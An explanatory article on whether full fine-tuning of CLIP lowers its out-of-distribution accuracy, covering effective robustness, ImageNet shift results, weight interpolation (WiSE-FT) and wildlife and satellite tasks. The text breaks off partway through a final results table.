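# Does Full Fine-Tuning Lower a Pre-Trained Model's Accuracy on Out-of-Distribution Data?

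## What does it mean to say that fine-tuning hurts out-of-distribution performance?

Fine-tuning is further training of a neural network that has already learned from a large, general body of data. An engineer trains the network on labelled examples of one task, adjusting its weights (the numbers inside the network that determine its output) until it does that task well. Accuracy on new examples from the same source usually goes up. Accuracy on examples of a different kind, called out-of-distribution (OOD) data, sometimes goes up too, but sometimes drops below its level before fine-tuning.

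Fine-tuning all the weights often lowers OOD accuracy in image classifiers built on CLIP, a network that learned from images and their captions. The drop is common enough there that *The Geometry of Robustness* (Chopra, Halbe and colleagues, 2026) presents as a success a tuning method that left CLIP's OOD accuracy at 57.0%, compared with 57.4% before tuning. For other models and other tasks, fine-tuning often doesn't lower OOD accuracy. Part of the disagreement arises because people use "hurts out-of-distribution performance" to refer to several different comparisons, and a model can do badly on one and well on another.

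### Pre-training and zero-shot use

Pre-training is the broad first stage of learning. To pre-train CLIP, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*). CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which each turn their input into a vector, a list of numbers. For each batch of N images and their N texts, CLIP was trained to identify the N real pairs among the N × N possible pairings. Training pulled the vectors of the real pairs towards the same direction and pushed the others apart. Each batch had 32,768 real pairs, and so about a billion possible pairings.

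A model trained this way can classify images, even though the training includes no explicit classification task. To tell lemons from bananas, for example, one writes a caption for each class, "A photo of a lemon." and "A photo of a banana.", and runs both through the text encoder. The image encoder turns the picture into a vector, and the model predicts the class whose caption vector is closest to it in angle. This is zero-shot use, which means the model does the task with no training on that task's dataset. (A language model works zero-shot when someone asks it the question in words.) On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories, the best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy this way. That matches the original ResNet-50, a standard image network trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled examples.

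But the zero-shot score depends on the captions. Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 points on ImageNet by adding "A photo of a" before the class name, and another 3.5 by averaging over 80 different phrasings. Whether a fine-tuned model falls below zero-shot therefore depends on which captions were used, and poorly chosen captions make fine-tuning look better than it should.

### Which weights change

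It helps to write the classifier down. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, use the form

f(x) = g(x, V)ᵀ W

where g is the image encoder, V its weights, and W a final layer with one column per class. Zero-shot CLIP already has this form, with the caption vectors as the columns of W.

Full fine-tuning adjusts V and W together to reduce the error on the training examples. Linear probing freezes V and trains only W, so the encoder's output for each image stays the same. LoRA, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced for language models, falls between the two. It freezes each original weight matrix and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, which it trains. If the original matrix is 1,000 by 1,000 and the thin matrices have width 8, LoRA trains 16,000 numbers instead of a million. On GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, it can cut the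 number of trainable weights by a factor of 10,000. A LoRA result is therefore weak evidence about full fine-tuning, in either direction. This applies to the 57.0% above, which came from LoRA with two added safeguards.

Researchers do not always use these names carefully. When Radford and colleagues adapted CLIP to ImageNet, they fitted a linear classifier to frozen features and said they did not know whether end-to-end fine-tuning would behave the same way. Wortsman and colleagues cite that experiment as a case where fine-tuning reduced robustness, though they also test both variants separately.

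Changing the encoder's weights does not do damage by itself, either. In what it calls a toy experiment, *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) compares tuning CLIP on 100,000 labelled ImageNet images with tuning it on 100,000 noisy image-text pairs from the web, both for ten epochs (passes through the data) at the same learning rate. Generalisation fell slightly after tuning on the ImageNet images, while zero-shot performance rose slightly after tuning on the web pairs, which resemble CLIP's pre-training data. These effects are small, but they suggest that the content of the fine-tuning data matters as well as the number of weights that change.

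### In-distribution and out-of-distribution data

In-distribution (ID) data are test data from the same source as the fine-tuning data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) data differ from them in some systematic way. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) follows the usual arrangement for image classifiers, in which ImageNet photographs are ID and several companion test sets are OOD. ImageNet-Sketch has about fifty sketch-style images for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. A sketch of a lemon, for example, may lack the yellow skin and the kitchen table that appear in a photograph. ImageNet-R contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions. ImageNet-V2 is much closer to ImageNet, because its makers collected new photographs using a similar procedure.

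Whether a dataset is out-of-distribution (OOD) depends on how it relates to the fine-tuning data, not on whether it is strange or difficult. In one experiment in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022), the fine-tuning data are sketches, and ordinary photographs count as OOD, along with clip art and paintings.

Pre-training makes it less clear which data is out-of-distribution (OOD). Wortsman and colleagues avoid the terms "in-distribution" (ID) and "OOD" because a zero-shot model has not trained on ImageNet's training set, so ImageNet is not really in-distribution for it. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) keeps the terms and uses ID for the task-specific training set, even when the model was first trained on plenty of other data. Under this usage, which is the common one, a sketch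 can be OOD for the fine-tuned model even though the pre-trained model was trained on thousands of sketches from the web.

CLIP also does much worse on data unlike its pre-training data. Radford and colleagues found almost nothing resembling MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, in their 400 million image-text pairs, and zero-shot CLIP classified only 88% of the digits correctly. Logistic regression on the raw pixels, a very simple classifier, did better. High zero-shot accuracy on OOD test sets may be due in large part to similar data in pre-training.

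### Worse than what?

"Fine-tuning hurts" is a comparison with the other half missing. Three different halves turn up in the literature.

One can compare the fine-tuned model with the zero-shot model it started from to see whether it would have been better not to fine-tune. Wortsman and colleagues made this comparison in the best-known CLIP result, where average accuracy over five ImageNet shifts fell from 73.4% to 68.6% after fine-tuning.

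One can compare the fine-tuned model with a linear probe on the same pre-trained network. This comparison helps an engineer who plans to train on labelled data decide how many weights to train. Across ten distribution shifts, Kumar and colleagues found that full fine-tuning beat linear probing on ID data (85% to 83%) but did worse on OOD data (59% to 66%). Their explanation is that fine-tuning distorts the pre-trained features. The two exceptions to the OOD result were ImageNet-V2 and CIFAR-10.1, both near copies of the ID data. Some of these experiments started from MoCo, which learned from images without any text and so has no comparable zero-shot score to use as a baseline.

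One can also compare the fine-tuned model with a network of the same kind trained on the task from scratch. Fine-tuned models tend to do well in this comparison. Miller and colleagues tested small everyday images, satellite images and wildlife photographs, and in all three cases networks pre-trained on ImageNet did better on both ID and OOD data than networks trained from scratch.

A fine-tuned network can do worse out of distribution than both its zero-shot version and a linear probe, and still do better than a network trained from scratch. Only the comparison with the zero-shot model can show that fine-tuning *lowered* accuracy, because only that model is an earlier state of the same network. If the fine-tuned model does worse than a linear probe, there was a better way to use the data, but fine-tuning may still have improved on the zero-shot model.

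In the cases so far, the task stays the same and only the inputs change, as when a model names objects first in photographs and then in sketches. Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at other tasks, which is usually called forgetting. *Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports results for five fine-tuned versions of Llama 2-Chat 7B, a language model that already followed instructions. Some of the versions were trained on questions about images. Instruction-following scores fell in four of the five. A model can forget other tasks while its OOD accuracy on the new task rises, so evidence of one loss does not establish the other.

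### Effective robustness

Even with the comparison fixed, out-of-distribution performance can be measured either by accuracy on the shifted data or by how far accuracy falls from the standard test set to the shifted one. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give the example of a model with 80% accuracy on the standard test set and 75% on the shifted one, and a second model with 90% and 76%. The second model is one point more accurate on the shifted data, but its accuracy falls by 14 points, compared with 5 for the first.

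Their solution was to ask what OOD accuracy one should *expect* from a model, given its ID accuracy. They evaluated 204 ImageNet models and fitted a line through the standard ones, those without special robustness training or extra data. Call the line's prediction β. The effective robustness of a model is then

effective robustness = OOD accuracy − β(ID accuracy)

A model on the line scores zero, however accurate it is, while one above it has higher OOD accuracy than expected from its ID accuracy.

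This is useful only if the points fall near a line, and for many shifts they do, remarkably closely. Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern deep networks. For 219 models with ImageNet as ID and ImageNet-V2 as OOD, the line explained 99.6% of the variation. On the image sets where they varied training time, the amount of training data or the model's settings, these changes moved models along the line. There are exceptions, such as tissue slides from different hospitals. There, models with the same 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies anywhere from 50% (chance) to 95%, so effective robustness means little on that kind of shift.

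An invented example shows how the two scores come apart. Let the baseline be

predicted OOD accuracy = 0.9 × ID accuracy − 10

| Model | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Predicted OOD | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68 | 60 | 51.2 | +8.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 81 | 63 | 62.9 | +0.1 |

Fine-tuning raised OOD accuracy by 3 points but removed nearly all the effective robustness, because a model with 81% ID accuracy should get about 63% OOD accuracy anyway. A report on this table could therefore say either that fine-tuning "destroyed the model's robustness" or that it "improved OOD accuracy."

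The invented line predicts a negative OOD accuracy for any model with an ID accuracy below about 11%, which is impossible. When fitting real baselines, researchers therefore stretch both axes first, usually with the logit, ln(p / (1 − p)), or the very similar probit, the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. On a logit axis, the step from 90% to 95% is about as long as the step from 50% to 68%.

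Why should there be a line at all, and why would a pre-trained model sit above it? Miller and colleagues offer a toy model. Examples of two classes scatter around the points +μ and −μ in a space of many dimensions, with noise of size σ. The shift multiplies μ by α, multiplies the noise by γ, and adds a push of size β in a random direction Δ. (This β is a number, not the baseline.) Take a linear classifier θ of length one. On stretched axes its accuracies are

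ID: θ·μ / σ

OOD: (α θ·μ + β θ·Δ) / (γσ)

In a high-dimensional space, a random direction Δ is almost certainly close to perpendicular to θ, so θ·Δ is nearly zero. This leaves the ID value times α/γ, a slope that is the same for every classifier. The argument requires θ to be independent of Δ. Pre-training can break that condition because a large and varied dataset may contain information about the shift, and a model with that information can lie above the line.

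The pattern in the invented table does occur in practice. In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) measured pre-trained image networks after every epoch of fine-tuning. Effective robustness rose, peaked partway through and then declined, while ID and OOD accuracy both kept rising. By the end, no effective robustness was left on ImageNet-V2, but some remained on ImageNet-R and on ObjectNet, a set of images of objects in varied scenes.

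Effective robustness also depends on which test set counts as ID. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, compared ImageNet classifiers with CLIP models trained on web images. The CLIP models looked more robust when ImageNet was the ID test set, but the ImageNet models looked more robust when the ID test set was made from the web images. This is because models score lower on an ID test set unlike their training data, and a lower ID score reduces the OOD accuracy they are expected to reach. When Shi and colleagues predicted OOD accuracy from both ID scores at once, the average advantage of CLIP models trained on LAION, a public collection of web images and captions, fell from 6.0 points to zero.

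The same correction nearly eliminates the gap between zero-shot and fine-tuned models. Among models pre-trained on LAION, a set of downloaded zero-shot models averaged +22.6 points of effective robustness by the usual measure, while a set of fully fine-tuned models averaged −1.3. With both ID scores in the prediction, the averages were +1.3 and +2.0. The two sets contained different networks, so this doesn't compare the same models before and after fine-tuning. The method also requires knowing what a model was trained on, which rules out the original CLIP because its data is private. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat a loss of effective robustness as evidence of damage. Comparing OOD accuracy before and after fine-tuning avoids this problem because it needs no baseline.

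## What happens when CLIP is fine-tuned on ImageNet?

Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet raises its ImageNet accuracy by about 10 to 16 points. Accuracy also rises on a close copy of ImageNet, but it falls, often by more than 10 points, on artistic renditions and on photographs chosen for being hard. Several teams have reported these changes since 2021, but their results differ on sketches and on whether average accuracy on shifted data drops a lot or hardly at all.

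Wortsman and colleagues use CLIP's caption vectors, averaged over 80 phrasings, as the final layer's initial weights, so the network starts out identical to the zero-shot classifier. They then train the image encoder and the final layer together on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled photographs for ten epochs. For ViT-B/16, one of the smaller CLIP models, they process 512 images per step, for about 25,000 steps in total. The learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step, rises to 3 × 10⁻⁵ and then gradually falls. They test the finished network on ImageNet's own test set and five shifted ones, none of which it trained on.

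(The name ViT-B/16 stands for a vision transformer of "base" size that reads an image in patches of 16 by 16 pixels. ViT-B/32 reads coarser patches. ViT-L/14 is a larger network with finer ones.)

### Scores on each test set

The class labels stay the same throughout, and only the pictures change. These are Wortsman and colleagues' accuracies for ViT-B/16, in per cent:

| Test set | What differs from ImageNet | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | Change |
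|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Nothing | 68.3 | 81.3 | +13.0 |
| ImageNet-V2 | New photographs, collected by a similar procedure | 61.9 | 70.9 | +9.0 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Sketches instead of photographs | 48.2 | 46.3 | −1.9 |
| ObjectNet | Objects in varied scenes, 113 shared classes | 53.0 | 49.6 | −3.4 |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, sculptures and other renditions, 200 classes | 77.6 | 65.6 | −12.0 |
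| ImageNet-A | Photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong, 200 classes | 49.8 | 36.7 | −13.1 |
| Average of the five shifts | | 58.1 | 53.8 | −4.3 |

The biggest loss is on ImageNet-A, which contains ordinary photographs with no change of style. Its makers kept images that a ResNet-50 had misclassified, so the set concentrates the mistakes such a network tends to make. Zero-shot CLIP was never trained on ImageNet's labels, so it was less likely to make the same mistakes. Fine-tuning may teach CLIP to make them, though these scores alone can't show that.

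The loss on ObjectNet is probably larger than reported. Wortsman and colleagues wrote the captions for ObjectNet with ImageNet's class names, and they note that zero-shot CLIP can score 2.3 points higher with ObjectNet's own names. Using that higher score as the baseline would increase the loss.

The average change of −4.3 points does not represent any of the five test sets well, because it combines a gain of 9 points on ImageNet-V2 with two losses of 12 or more. Without ImageNet-V2, the average loss would be 7.6 points.

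### Where the runs differ

Nam, Heo and Lee (2024), in *Lipsum-FT*, fine-tuned three sizes of CLIP and averaged five runs of each. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Versatile Robust Fine-Tuning of Zero-shot Models*, report scores for two sizes, and Chopra and colleagues (2026) report scores for ViT-B/32. The table shows the change in accuracy, in points, from the zero-shot model to the fully fine-tuned one. A dash means the team did not report a score for that test set.

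| Source | Model | ImageNet | V2 | R | A | Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nam and colleagues | ViT-B/32 | +16.0 | +10.8 | −8.6 | −12.2 | +1.0 | – |
| Kim and colleagues | ViT-B/32 | +12.5 | +8.8 | −12.3 | −11.4 | −2.5 | −5.0 |
| Chopra and colleagues | ViT-B/32 | +11.5 | +7.3 | −8.0 | −10.2 | +1.9 | – |
| Wortsman and colleagues | ViT-B/16 | +13.0 | +9.0 | −12.0 | −13.1 | −1.9 | −3.4 |
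| Nam and colleagues | ViT-B/16 | +14.6 | +10.5 | −7.8 | −12.9 | +1.3 | – |
| Kim and colleagues | ViT-B/16 | +12.4 | +8.5 | −13.6 | −14.9 | −3.2 | −4.9 |
| Nam and colleagues | ViT-L/14 | +10.2 | +5.6 | −6.5 | −11.4 | −0.7 | – |
| Wortsman and colleagues | ViT-L/14, 336-pixel images | +9.6 | +6.3 | −9.2 | −12.3 | −3.0 | −5.8 |

ImageNet-V2 goes up in every row. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A go down in every row, and so does ObjectNet wherever anyone measured it. (The rows are not all fully independent. Kim and colleagues' scores for weight interpolation on ViT-B/16 match Wortsman and colleagues' to the decimal, so at least part of their table repeats the earlier work.)

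Results are least consistent on sketches. Nam and colleagues' ViT-B/16 gained 1.3 points, and the spread across their five runs was only 0.2 points, so the gain was not an accident of one run. They used a gentler recipe than Wortsman and colleagues, with a third of the peak learning rate (10⁻⁵) and smaller batches, but trained on about the same number of images. The gentler recipe could explain both the gain on sketches and their smaller losses on ImageNet-R. However, their ViT-L/14 lost 0.7 points on sketches with the same learning rate, so the pre-trained model matters too.

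The initialization of the final layer also affects accuracy. When Nam and colleagues initialized it with zeros instead of caption vectors, ViT-B/16 was slightly more accurate on ImageNet (83.1% vs. 82.8%) but less accurate on ImageNet-R (64.2% vs. 68.5%).

Because fine-tuning raises accuracy on some test sets and lowers it on others, the choice of test sets can determine whether average OOD accuracy rises or falls. Chopra and colleagues average ImageNet-V2, Sketch and R, and plain fine-tuning raised that average slightly, from 55.6% to 56.0%. They put ImageNet-A in a separate category. With ImageNet-A included, the four-set average for the same run falls from 49.9% to 47.6%.

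Their overall OOD score also includes datasets unrelated to ImageNet. The score was 57.4% before tuning and 57.0% after their own method. Both numbers equal the mean of two averages, one over the three ImageNet shifts and one over eight unrelated datasets of things like cars, flowers and textures. On the three ImageNet shifts alone, their method lowered accuracy from 55.6% to 54.4%. The eight other datasets have different classes from ImageNet, so a drop there is closer to forgetting than to a failure on shifted images. Plain fine-tuning lowered accuracy on them by 2.1 points.

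Fine-tuning can also make a model's confidence less reliable, which accuracy does not measure. Nam and colleagues measured calibration error, the typical gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. On ImageNet-Sketch, fine-tuning ViT-B/16 raised accuracy from 46.7% to 48.0% but also raised calibration error from 4.5 points to 15.9. On ImageNet-V2, calibration error rose from 2.3 points to 7.5, even though accuracy improved by more than 10 points. A user who relies on the model's confidence to decide which answers to check could therefore be worse off after fine-tuning, even when accuracy improves.

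### Is the encoder to blame?

Wortsman and colleagues' experiments suggest that most of the loss comes from changing the encoder, which linear probing leaves alone. Linear probing on ViT-B/16 lowered the average accuracy across the five shifts from 58.4% to 57.2%, while full fine-tuning lowered it to 53.8%. For the large model, linear probing lowered the average by 0.8 points and full fine-tuning by 4.8.

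Nam and colleagues found the opposite ranking. Over their four test sets, a linear probe on ViT-B/16 averaged 54.4% and the fully fine-tuned model 57.1%, both below zero-shot CLIP at 59.3%. Wortsman and colleagues' linear probe averaged about 58.5% on the same four sets. Both teams froze the same encoder, so the four-point difference between the probes must come from how they trained the final layer or prepared the images. The comparison with linear probing is therefore an unreliable measure of how much harm the encoder's changes do, at least for CLIP. The comparison with zero-shot CLIP is more reliable.

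### Learning rate and training time

Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/16 on ImageNet with different learning rates. Raising the rate from 10⁻⁷ to 3 × 10⁻⁵ increased accuracy on ImageNet by 5 points but reduced accuracy under distribution shift by 8 points.

The trade-off gets much worse at the highest learning rates. With ten epochs of training, learning rates of 3 × 10⁻⁶ and 3 × 10⁻⁵ gave ImageNet accuracies only 0.3 points apart, but accuracy under shift differed by as much as 8 points. ImageNet accuracy alone would give almost no reason to prefer either model. Nam and colleagues' procedure ignores such differences when choosing a model, because they checked the model every 1,000 steps and kept the version with the best ImageNet validation accuracy.

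The standard run, at 3 × 10⁻⁵, ended with 53.8% on the five shifts. Eight points more would be about 62%, which is above zero-shot CLIP's 58.1% by a fairly wide margin, even allowing for rounding. So it seems that full fine-tuning of the same model on the same photographs can raise or lower average OOD accuracy, depending on a setting that barely affects ImageNet accuracy.

Longer training has a similar effect to a higher learning rate. Nam and colleagues tried learning rates from 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁵ with 50,000 steps, and then 10,000 to 100,000 steps with the learning rate fixed at 10⁻⁵. OOD accuracy on the ImageNet shifts fell as either the learning rate or the number of steps increased. The longest run was about twenty passes through ImageNet. Oh, Kang and Ryu (2026) report in *Re-calibrated Contrastive Loss for Transformation-Aware Prompt Conditioning in Vision-Language Models* that the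 trade-off between ID and OOD accuracy also grows as training continues for several newer ways of fine-tuning CLIP.

Heavier data augmentation, which alters the training images with random crops, flips and colour changes, does not remove the problem. Wortsman and colleagues saw similar trends when they repeated their sweep with it.

### Effective robustness during training

Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet with the standard recipe lowers its average OOD accuracy. But in Andreassen and colleagues' runs, OOD accuracy kept rising, even as effective robustness declined later in training.

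Starting accuracy probably explains the difference. A network pre-trained on images without captions usually has no final layer for the new classes, so it starts near chance, and almost anything it learns about those classes improves its accuracy on every test set. CLIP starts at 68% on ImageNet and 78% on ImageNet-R, so its accuracy has much more room to fall.

Andreassen and colleagues found that networks pre-trained on larger and more diverse datasets showed more effective robustness during fine-tuning. Stopping early to keep this robustness results in lower ID accuracy, and none of the remedies they tried preserved the robustness at high accuracy.

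Fine-tuned CLIP keeps some advantage over other networks. Wortsman and colleagues also tested an EfficientNet-B6, an image classifier unrelated to CLIP, which reaches 86.5% on ImageNet, close to the 86.2% of their large fine-tuned CLIP model. CLIP does much better on ImageNet-R (79.8% to 65.6%), somewhat better on ObjectNet (63.3% to 58.3%), and slightly worse on ImageNet-V2. Andreassen and colleagues' networks showed much the same pattern at the end of fine-tuning.

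### Averaging the two networks

Wortsman and colleagues' remedy takes one line of arithmetic. Let θ₀ be the weights of the zero-shot model and θ₁ the weights after fine-tuning. Weight interpolation, which they call WiSE-FT, uses

θ(α) = (1 − α) θ₀ + α θ₁

where α lies between 0 and 1. At α = 0.5, every weight in the new network is halfway between its old and its fine-tuned value. The result is a single network of the original size, so it costs no more to run.

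It is odd that averaging the weights works, because a neural network is not a linear function of its weights. Averaging the weights of two networks trained from different random starting points normally gives a network no better than an untrained one. One reason is that the order of the units inside a network is arbitrary. The seventh unit of a layer might respond to wheels in one network and to fur in the other, so the averaged unit is useful for detecting neither.

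Fine-tuning avoids this because it starts from θ₀, so the units can largely keep their roles. Wortsman and colleagues cite earlier evidence that error stays low along the straight line between the weights of two networks fine-tuned from the same starting point. They found something similar between the zero-shot and the fine-tuned CLIP. At every α they tried, accuracy on ImageNet and all five shifts was at least as high as the average of the two models' accuracies, weighted by α. They say it is still an open question why accuracy follows this pattern.

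The reason an average can beat *both* networks is easier to see when only the final layer has changed. The encoder g is then the same in both models, and the formula becomes

g(x)ᵀ[(1 − α) W₀ + α W₁] = (1 − α) g(x)ᵀW₀ + α g(x)ᵀW₁

Averaging the weights is then the same as averaging the two models' class scores. Suppose the zero-shot model gives a sketch of a lemon a score of 9 for "lemon" and 5 for "banana", while the fine-tuned model gives it 6 and 7. The average scores are 7.5 for "lemon" and 6 for "banana", so "lemon" wins, because the zero-shot model's 4-point margin for "lemon" is larger than the fine-tuned model's 1-point margin for "banana".

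Averaging the fine-tuned and zero-shot models helps if each has wide margins where it is usually right, and Wortsman and colleagues found that they do. The fine-tuned model had larger margins than the zero-shot model on ImageNet but smaller ones under distribution shift. When the two disagreed on shifted images, the average more often matched the zero-shot model's prediction, except on ImageNet-V2.

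When all the weights change, the equation above no longer holds, but averaging the outputs of the two full networks gives similar improvements with twice the compute. Combining zero-shot CLIP's outputs with those of the EfficientNet-B6, which was not fine-tuned from CLIP, raised the EfficientNet's average accuracy under shift from 62.3% to 75.9% and lowered its ImageNet accuracy by 0.3 points. So a good part of the benefit comes from combining two models that make different mistakes, rather than from undoing fine-tuning in particular.

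Weight interpolation undoes some of the change that fine-tuning makes to the encoder's outputs. Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, compared these outputs before and after fine-tuning using a similarity score on which 1 means the same geometry. Similarity to the zero-shot model was 0.40 after plain fine-tuning, 0.83 after weight interpolation, and 0.67 when the two encoders' outputs were averaged directly.

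The path from one ViT-B/16 model to the other looks like this in Wortsman and colleagues' results:

| α | ImageNet | V2 | R | A | Average of the five shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero-shot) | 68.3 | 61.9 | 77.6 | 49.8 | 58.1 |
| 0.05 | 70.7 | 64.0 | 78.6 | 51.5 | 59.6 |
| 0.2 | 76.4 | 68.7 | 80.1 | 54.2 | 62.5 |
| 0.4 | 80.5 | 72.1 | 79.6 | 53.8 | 63.5 |
| 0.5 | 81.7 | 72.8 | 78.7 | 52.2 | 63.0 |
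| 0.8 | 82.5 | 72.8 | 72.7 | 44.6 | 58.9 |
| 1 (fine-tuned) | 81.3 | 70.9 | 65.6 | 36.7 | 53.8 |

At α = 0.5, the network beats plain fine-tuning by 9.2 points on the shifted sets and by 0.4 points on ImageNet. It also beats zero-shot CLIP on all five shifted sets. The large model also improves on plain fine-tuning, scoring 86.8% on ImageNet and 76.9% on the shifted sets, compared with 86.2% and 68.6%.

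In the top rows of the table, a small move from the zero-shot weights towards the fine-tuned ones improves accuracy on every test set, including the two that end up losing 12 points or more. This suggests that ImageNet training teaches CLIP some things that also help on paintings and hard photographs. The damage comes from moving too far towards the fine-tuned weights, which fits the learning-rate results.

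Penalizing the distance between the weights and their starting values during training has worked less well. When Nam and colleagues tried this on ViT-B/16, accuracy averaged 57.3% across the four sets, barely above the 57.1% of plain fine-tuning. Wortsman and colleagues also tried such a penalty, as well as lower learning rates and fewer epochs, and none of these matched the best trade-offs from interpolation. Nam and colleagues had more success with a penalty on the model's outputs, which discourages changes in how strongly each image matches random strings of text. This method averaged 62.7% across the four sets and reached 83.3% on ImageNet, but it stayed below zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A.

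Results for interpolation are less consistent than those for plain fine-tuning. Kim and colleagues report that interpolation with ViT-B/32 reaches 76.6% on ImageNet and 70.2% on ImageNet-R, beating both the zero-shot and the fine-tuned model on each. For the same model, Chopra and colleagues (2026) report 70.2% on ImageNet, 4.7 points below plain fine-tuning, and 63.8% on ImageNet-R, 5 points below zero-shot CLIP.

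A different α may explain the lower ImageNet accuracy, but not the loss on ImageNet-R. An interpolated network lies a fraction α of the way from the original weights to the fine-tuned ones. Chopra and colleagues report that their interpolated weights had moved 0.08 from the originals, relative to the originals' size, compared with 0.38 for plain fine-tuning. If both figures come from the same fine-tuned model, α was about 0.2. In Wortsman and colleagues' run, α = 0.2 also left ImageNet accuracy about 5 points below plain fine-tuning, but it raised ImageNet-R accuracy above the zero-shot score.

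## How does the result change with the image task and the pre-trained model?

Full fine-tuning usually raises OOD accuracy when the pre-trained model starts out bad at the task. On wildlife camera photos and satellite images, it roughly doubles or triples CLIP's OOD score, whereas on ImageNet it lowers accuracy on most of the shifted test sets. The pre-trained model also matters, but researchers often fine-tune different models with different settings, and the settings can matter more than the model.

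### Wildlife cameras and satellite images

iWildCam is a collection of photographs from camera traps, which are cameras left outdoors to record passing animals. The model has to choose among 182 classes. The ID test photographs come from the same cameras as the training photographs but from different days, while the OOD photographs come from cameras that the training set does not include. Each camera has its own angle, lighting and background, so a model that has learned to associate one particular clearing with deer gets no help from that at a new site.

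The usual score on iWildCam is macro F1. For each species, precision P is the share of the model's predictions of that species that are correct, and recall R is the share of that species' photographs that the model labels correctly. F1 is 2PR / (P + R), and macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores across species. Because a rare species counts as much as a common one, a model that recognises only the common animals scores badly.

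FMoW consists of satellite images in 62 categories, such as "hospital". The training images date from 2002 to 2013 and the OOD test images from 2016 to 2018. The OOD score is the model's accuracy in the region of the world where it does worst.

Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned their large CLIP model, ViT-L/14, on both tasks. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* reports the same experiment with the smaller ViT-B/16.

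| Test set | Model | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, ID | ViT-B/16 | 8.7 | 48.1 | +39.4 |
| iWildCam, OOD | ViT-B/16 | 11.0 | 35.0 | +24.0 |
| iWildCam, ID | ViT-L/14 | 15.1 | 52.1 | +37.0 |
| iWildCam, OOD | ViT-L/14 | 15.5 | 39.9 | +24.4 |
| FMoW, ID | ViT-B/16 | 20.4 | 68.5 | +48.1 |
| FMoW, OOD | ViT-B/16 | 18.7 | 39.2 | +20.5 |
| FMoW, ID | ViT-L/14 | 28.0 | 73.3 | +45.3 |
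| FMoW, OOD | ViT-L/14 | 23.8 | 46.0 | +22.2 |

These gains are much too large to be noise. The ViT-B/16 scores are averages over five runs, with 95% confidence intervals of less than a point either way. Poor captions probably don't explain them either, since Wortsman and colleagues wrote captions by hand for both datasets.

Zero-shot CLIP does about equally well on old and new cameras, because it has trained on neither. Fine-tuning more than doubles the large model's score on new cameras, but that score is still 12 points lower than its score on old ones.

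In the ViT-B/16 experiments, full fine-tuning outperformed a linear probe on both tasks, scoring 35.0 versus 31.1 on OOD iWildCam and 39.2 versus 30.5 on OOD FMoW. Kumar and colleagues found the opposite on average across their ten distribution shifts. On FMoW, the probe also scored 20 points lower than full fine-tuning on ID data, which suggests that CLIP's frozen features lack much of what the satellite task needs.

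Miller and colleagues fine-tuned networks pre-trained on ImageNet and checked whether they followed the same ID–OOD line as networks trained from scratch. The result depended on the task. On FMoW, the pre-trained networks followed the same line. Pre-training raised OOD accuracy only by as much as the higher ID accuracy predicted, so it gave no effective robustness. The same was true for CIFAR-10.2, a recreation of the test set of CIFAR-10, which has small photographs in ten classes. On iWildCam, the pre-trained networks followed a different, higher line.

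Miller and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that the difference has to do with viewpoint. ImageNet shows objects from many angles, and a network that has learned to ignore the angle should cope better with a new camera. Satellite images are all taken from above, so ignoring the angle should help little on FMoW. The iWildCam lines also fit less closely than most, explaining 88% of the variation among pre-trained networks and only 54% among those trained from scratch. The choice of weight decay (a penalty on large weights) also appeared to shift the relationship.

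### The headroom account

According to the headroom account, the net change in OOD accuracy is what the model learns about the task minus what it loses of its earlier ability. A model with weak zero-shot performance should therefore tend to gain OOD accuracy, and a strong one should be more likely to lose it.

It can be written exactly. Let z be the share of OOD test images that the zero-shot model classifies correctly. Suppose fine-tuning corrects a share r of the images the model used to get wrong, and breaks a share b of those it used to get right. Then

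change in OOD accuracy = (1 − z) r − z b

which is positive whenever z is below r / (r + b). With r = 0.3 and b = 0.2, for example, the break-even point is a zero-shot accuracy of 60%. A model that starts at 20% gains 20 points, and one that starts at 80% loses 10, even though fine-tuning corrects and breaks the same shares of images in both.

The explanation is therefore partly arithmetic, because the large CLIP model could not have lost more than 23.8 points on FMoW even if it had unlearned everything. Fine-tuning may also have removed something useful despite the net gain. When Wortsman and colleagues averaged the zero-shot and fine-tuned weights equally, OOD accuracy on FMoW rose from 46.0% to 49.5%, while ID accuracy fell by only 0.3 points. The old weights therefore seem to have contained useful information that the fine-tuned model lacked, although averaging two models can also help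 when neither has lost anything.

The real test is whether r and b are similar enough across tasks for the starting accuracy to predict the result. The table below lists Wortsman and colleagues' results for the same large CLIP model, from the weakest zero-shot score to the strongest. (The iWildCam row uses macro F1, so the formula applies to it only loosely.)

| OOD test set | Fine-tuned on | Zero-shot | Change after fine-tuning |
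|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, new cameras | iWildCam | 15.5 | +24.4 |
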